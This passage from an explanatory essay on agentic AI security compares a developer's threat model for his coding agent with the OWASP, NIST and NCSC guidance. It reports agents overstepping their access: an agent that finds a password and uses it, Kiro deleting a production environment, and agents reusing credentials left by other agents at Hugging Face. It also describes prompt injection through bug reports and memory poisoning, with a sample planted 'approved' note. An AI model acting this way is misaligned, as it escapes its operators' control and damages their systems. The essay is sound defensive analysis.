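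The agent still reads strangers' text and changes code. Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* advises against letting an agent act autonomously if it has three risky capabilities in the same session. One of these is the ability to change files or systems or communicate externally. Removing the agent's right to publish limits that capability but does not eliminate it.

### What the OWASP list adds

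The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists the main security risks of agents and is separate from OWASP's list for language models. Comparing it with Marek's five scenarios shows which risks he has missed.

| OWASP risk | Place in Marek's threat model |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Outsider's text |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Outsider's text; partly honest error |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Stolen token |
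| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Malicious package |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Outsider's text; malicious package |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Missing |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Missing |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Partly shared fault |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Marek's review of releases |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Missing |

Memory poisoning would matter if the copies kept shared notes. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes it as planting false knowledge that can affect later sessions or other agents. A stranger might get one copy to record that "the maintainers have approved the diagnostic helper", and later copies would find this in the firm's own notes, where it would look more trustworthy than in a bug report.

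Astrix's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped* defines rogue agents as compromised or misaligned agents that diverge from intended behaviour. Marek's honest-error scenario covers a wrong judgement about a test, but not an agent that finds his npm password in an old file and uses it because a release is late. After the PocketOS and Hugging Face incidents, he should add that scenario.

OWASP also recommends "least agency", which Aikido explains as giving an agent only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, bounded tasks. It goes further than least privilege by limiting which decisions the agent may make as well as what it can access. Marek applied it by keeping the release decision for himself.

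Marek can't tell from the list which risk to tackle first, because that depends on who uses his library. The list has no separate entry for honest mistakes, although TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts and excessive rights among the causes of tool misuse. The entry for cascading failures comes closest to describing the fault that Marek's copies share, but a cascade spreads from one agent to another, while his copies can make the same mistake without communicating.

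### What NIST asks for

NIST's February 2026 concept paper suggests a use case very close to Marek's, in which agents develop and deploy software in automated pipelines. Booth and colleagues ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human's approval, make its logs tamper-proof, and limit the damage after a prompt injection. They also propose tracking where an agent's input came from and using that information when deciding what the agent may do. The build system for `claimlink` could then hold back any change that began with a stranger's text until a person had read it.

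The paper covers agents inside an organization and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Its questions don't cover the packages an agent installs or the chance that many copies of the agent will fail together.

NIST followed it in August with the post on shared credentials and consent fatigue, and again on 27 October. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as a separate, accountable identity that the firm can trace to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

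One of the ten principles is to separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. Marek's new arrangement does this because GitHub refuses the agent's edits to the main copy whatever the agent decides. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy requires several controls together, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that always give the same answer to the same request. It also concedes that current standards don't fully meet all ten principles. As Biometric Update describes them, the principles are about identity and access, so they would help Marek more with the stolen token than with the malicious package. NIST plans to publish a practice guide with detailed examples.

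### What the NCSC asks for

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had approved. It starts earlier than NIST does, with how much autonomy the agent needs. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that organizations should then write a threat model that lists what is in scope, what is out of scope and which "red lines" the agent must not cross. They shouldn't rely on prompts to enforce those lines.

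Much of the advice would change Marek's set-up. The NCSC wants every agent in a sandbox, with network connections blocked by default. It suggests using a proxy, the broker in the stolen-token scenario, to add credentials to requests so that the agent never sees them. It also suggests running agents only in office hours until the controls are proven, which would have given Marek a chance to notice the pence error before the weekend. Stopping an agent may mean cutting its network access and its link to the model as well as ending the program.

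Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* says that when an agent contacts other organizations' systems, those organizations should be able to tell easily whose agent it is. Most access designs leave this out. If Marek's agent identified the firm it works for, a maintainer who got a strange request from it could call the firm.

The NCSC's strictest level of network control is hard to combine with this agent's job. It allows no outside connection and requires a model on the firm's own machines, but the agent has to receive public bug reports. Marek could have a small fixed program fetch the reports and pass them into the sandbox. That would protect the firm's keys, though a stranger's text would still reach the agent.

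Neither Turner nor Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* mentions advice on faults shared by many copies or on who should approve a software release. The NCSC calls its advice interim and is working on formal guidance to replace it.

The NCSC also helped write a stricter document in May with agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) suggests that organizations consider other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the agencies would ideally limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That limit would rule out an agent that releases software to 400 companies overnight, but it might allow one that sorts bug reports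 and drafts fixes.

### A new kind of threat model, or the old principles?

Security specialists disagree about whether agents need a new kind of threat model or whether firms should apply existing principles more strictly. Galluzzo told a conference that more respondents to NIST's concept paper favored "evolutionary" standards than "revolutionary" ones.

The best argument for the old principles is that the worst features of Marek's first design broke rules that firms have known for decades. He shared a personal credential, gave a program more rights than it needed, and let the same party write, review and release a change. The controls that fixed these problems all predate agents. According to Avoco Identity's *AI agent security best practices*, Amazon made a similar argument after its coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment, blaming misconfigured access controls and not the AI.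 Amazon had an obvious interest in that explanation, but it also fits PocketOS, which lost its database through a token with too many rights.

Firms already have staff, software and audits for access control, and a new framework could give them a reason to wait. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes NIST's warning that shared credentials and broad access will "only resurrect vulnerabilities" that specialists have spent decades trying to remove. The six agencies also recommend fitting agents into an organization's existing security model.

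The best argument for a new model is that a firm can follow the old rules and still leave out the main threat. Someone writing a conventional threat model of `claimlink` would list Marek, his token and the build job, but would have no reason to list the text of a bug report as a way to use Marek's rights, because Marek wouldn't obey instructions in it. Rajeev Raghunarayan of the security company Averlon, quoted by Information Security Buzz, says that agents change the risk model because they take actions, and that they may download packages and scripts when they get stuck.

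Detection may need new tools as well. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, who warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, machines and logins may miss prompt injections and unauthorized actions by agents, and that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several services. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but they fit what happened at Hugging Face, where agents moved between systems using credentials that other agents had left for them.

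The shared fault is the hardest case for defenders of the old principles. Marek's first design could have satisfied separation of duties on paper if he had given the writing and reviewing copies separate accounts, but both copies would still have missed the certificate problem. Defenders can rightly reply that separation of duties always required independent approvers. However, auditors usually check for independence by looking for two different people or accounts, and here they would also have to check whether both approvers run on the same model.

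The worked example supports the old-principles side on controls and the other side on how to describe the credential holder. Marek could have found every control in existing catalogues, but he needed to know how agents fail before he could decide where to put them. A firm could test how much this knowledge matters by giving two teams the same deployment, one with the firm's usual checklist and the other with both that checklist and the OWASP list, and comparing which attacks each team's defences stop.
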